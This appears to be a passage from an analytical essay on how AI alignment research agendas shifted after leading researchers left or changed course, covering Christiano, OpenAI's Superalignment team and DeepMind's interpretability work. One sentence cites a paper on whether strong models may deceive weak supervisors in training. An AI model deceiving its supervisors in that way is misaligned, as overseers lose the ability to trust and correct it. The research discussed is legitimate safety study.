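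Christiano changed course twice. The first and more informative change came at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded after leading alignment work on language models at OpenAI. There he turned to the mathematics of heuristic explanations, also called "heuristic arguments". *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* expressed respect for his earlier contributions but was "really skeptical" of the new direction, because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, not theory.

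Few alignment researchers followed Christiano into theory. The heuristic explanations agenda was still among the smallest in 2025, and most of the field stayed with the kind of work he had left. This suggests that alignment researchers don't simply follow their most respected colleagues, although the mathematics is difficult, so some may have wanted to follow him and been unable to.

In April 2024 the American government appointed Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ARC carried on under Jacob Hilton, whom Transformer describes as a former researcher at OpenAI, where Christiano had also worked. Another part of ARC, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities, had by then become a separate organisation called METR. Neither Hilton nor METR was an outsider in the sense Azoulay and colleagues used. The break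 may also be incomplete, since in 2026 Ngo still described heuristic arguments as Christiano's current research.

Irving also went into government, joining Britain's AI Security Institute. He explained that safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI progress, and that although he thought the arguments for doing it were often correct, he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He too has kept working on the same subject, debate between AIs, which he has been analysing with the mathematics of computational complexity.

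### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. Ngo's impression is that Sutskever turned to alignment largely because he began to take seriously the idea that a model might understand its own situation, after Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a talk about it at the company.

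The team's best-known project was weak-to-strong generalisation. A small model labels examples, a larger model trains on the labels, and the researchers measure how far the larger one outperforms the small one. The small model stands in for a human supervisor, and the larger one for an AI that the human can't fully check. A commenter replying to Ngo recalled that the project deliberately put alignment into terms that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work with, so that they would contribute. The commenter judged that this had not worked out, and thought the final paper reflected the ideas of Collin Burns, a junior member of the team, more than those of Sutskever or anyone else.

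Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to lead a team working on topics including weak-to-strong generalisation and using AI to automate alignment research. Sutskever started a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Schulman took charge of alignment at OpenAI, then left for Anthropic in August.

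The team disappeared, but its programme moved to a competitor, Anthropic. Ngo reports that Anthropic has pushed hard towards automating alignment research over the past year, and suspects that Leike had much to do with it. Researchers elsewhere also took up related questions. The link collection *‘AI safety’ tag* lists two papers from 2024, one by Yang and colleagues on whether strong models may deceive weak ones in this kind of training, and one by Kenton and colleagues on weak models judging strong ones. Both appeared within about two months of the resignations, so work on them must have begun while the team still existed, which is evidence that Sutskever and Leike had not kept others from working on the subject.

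OpenAI broke up another team that October, when Miles Brundage resigned. He had advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for advanced AI. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI and his AGI readiness* reports that his team's members were to join other teams. In both cases, a leader's exit coincided with a company decision, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the team's end. Leike's complaint about computing power suggests that his team's work had lost support before he left.

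Leaving can also increase a researcher's influence. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI and became a prominent critic of it. A commenter on Ngo's history pointed out that people listened to him partly because he had worked there, and that someone with the foresight never to join would have had trouble getting noticed. The commenter's own research group had held back ideas in 2023 that might have made AI more capable, and struggled to keep staff and raise money. Biologists who died could not use their former posts to win attention for a new cause, which is one more reason to expect these departures to have different effects from those deaths.

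### DeepMind narrows its interpretability work

Mechanistic interpretability changed course without any of its leaders leaving. In late 2025, the publication Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was effectively pulling back from some of its work on the subject. Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic, led DeepMind's interpretability team.

Nanda and his colleagues explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December. They would stop trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would instead choose problems that mattered for safety, use whatever method worked best, and check progress against measurable tasks. One reason was the team's March 2025 report that sparse autoencoders, the main tool for splitting a network's activity into recognisable concepts, did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent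 in users' requests. Another was that current models already behaved in worrying ways that researchers could study directly.

This is close to how Planck's critics say science should work. A senior researcher had invested years in an approach, tested it in a way that it could fail, and changed direction when it did. One critic of the field was less generous, arguing that the outcome had been foreseeable for years and that the approach had lasted partly because people admired Olah too much. That may be why people joined, but Olah was still at Anthropic and pursuing the ambitious version, so admiration for him was not enough to keep Nanda's team on it.

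DeepMind probably did less of the older research after the change, though no published headcount shows how much less. The same researchers took up the work that replaced it. Nothing indicates that the change drew in outsiders. They had little need to wait for one, since newcomers had been joining interpretability in large numbers while Olah and Nanda led it.

### Back to the neuron

Sparse autoencoders were themselves a response to the difficulty of interpreting single neurons, the individual units of a network. Olah's group had often studied single neurons when it worked on image recognition. Researchers then came to believe that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so has to spread each concept over many of them. A single neuron would then respond to several unrelated things, which would make it hard to learn much by studying it alone. By the early 2020s this was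 the standard view, and it justified much of the work on sparse coding.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, which makes the test easier to pass, because a neuron that goes up for legal language and down for recipes would count as two clean halves. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still have several jobs, provided it does them at different times.

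Cammarata had worked with Olah on the image-recognition research, and Anthropic's researchers had done more than anyone to establish the standard view. So the challenge came from within the group that had the largest stake in that view, about four years after it became standard. It is too early to know whether work on sparse coding will shrink or whether newcomers will study neurons instead.

### Weak entrenchment, or a field that follows its leaders?

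Several alignment agendas lost their leading position, their sponsor or a central assumption within about ten years, while the people who built them were still active. These reversals were quick compared with the decades for which bloodletting and the amyloid hypothesis held their positions, and an entrenched paradigm should be harder to change than these agendas were.

But a field can change direction quickly either because its researchers are open-minded or because they copy whatever its leading figures do. In the second case, the field will look open-minded while depending heavily on a few people's judgement.

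On balance, the cases count against this second reading. Christiano went into theory and few followed him. Yudkowsky gave up on technical research, but the agent foundations researchers carried on without him. Nanda left an approach that Olah still favoured. On the other side, Ngo observes that the part of the community closest to LessWrong now focuses a good deal on governance, as MIRI does. That could be imitation, or a shared response to AI systems improving faster than most people had expected.

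Leaders seem to have mattered most when they brought something besides their reputation. Irving brought DeepMind inside knowledge of a rival's models. Leike took a research programme to a company with the money and computers to continue it. Neither example shows how much of the effect came from the person and how much from the resources. The same is true of the Superalignment team, which lost its leaders and its place in the company's plans at about the same time.

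Progress in the models themselves is the most serious rival explanation for nearly everything described here, because it was changing the field throughout and would have done so whoever had stayed. Christiano's approach became practical when language models became good enough to train on human feedback. Nanda's team cited the behaviour of newer models as a reason to change. MIRI gave up on its research partly because it thought time was running out.

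### A study that could separate the explanations

Someone could adapt the design that Azoulay and colleagues used for star biologists. They would first choose leading alignment researchers by a fixed rule, such as citations or the number of people supervised, to avoid picking cases that suited an argument. They would then record the date of each departure, keeping changes of employer separate from changes of subject. Leike, for example, changed employer but continued to work on the same subject.

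The criteria for which work belongs to a leader's agenda need to stay the same after the leader leaves. A language model could compare papers and forum posts with what the leader wrote in the two years before leaving, and count those above a set level of similarity as part of the agenda. Labels such as "mechanistic" would be less reliable.

The study would match each agenda with others of similar size, age and growth whose leader stayed. It would then count the quarterly output of three groups: the leader's co-authors, colleagues and former trainees; other researchers already on the agenda; and newcomers. The competing explanations predict different patterns.

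| Explanation | Leader's collaborators | Others on the agenda | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader had deterred outsiders | Publish less on it | Little change | Publish more on it |
| The field follows its leaders | Move to the leader's new subject | Move there later | Start on the new subject |
| New AI models made the agenda less useful | Begin leaving before the departure | Leave at a similar rate | Also avoid matched agendas that rely on the same methods |
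| The employer withdrew support | Stop if they work there, continue if not | Little change | Little change |

The timing would especially help distinguish the second row from the third. If prosaic alignment was already growing before Christiano argued for it, he was describing a trend as much as leading it.

### Why the answer would still be uncertain

There are very few departures to study. If departures had no effect and newcomers' output were equally likely to rise or fall relative to the matched agendas, it would still rise after at least five of six departures about one time in nine. Only a rise after all six, which would happen by chance one time in 64, would be reasonably convincing.

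The life-science study covered 452 departures. If precision depends on the square root of the number of departures, a study of ten would have a margin of error almost seven times as wide. An increase in newcomers' output would have to be nearly 50 per cent to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and about 75 per cent for such a study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. A study that small could not reliably detect an effect the size of the one found in the life sciences.

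More researchers will leave, but some of the difficulties in judging the effects will remain. MIRI's change of priority, Christiano's appointment and the resignations at OpenAI all fell within the first half of 2024, so anything else that affected the field that year could be mistaken for their effect. Good comparisons are also scarce because the agendas share people, funders and employers. Anthropic's agendas would have been natural ones to compare with OpenAI's, but Leike changed them when he joined. The departures were also deliberate. MIRI left technical research because it expected the work to fail, so a later decline in that work might only mean that MIRI had been right.

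Alignment is easier to study than biomedicine in one respect, because the field is so small that a researcher could interview almost everyone involved. The researcher could ask the few hundred people who have changed alignment agendas since 2015 when they first thought of switching, whose work persuaded them, and whether they would have switched if the funding had not moved. People's memories of their own motives are unreliable, as Planck's were, but the researcher could check many of the answers against dated forum posts and grant applications.
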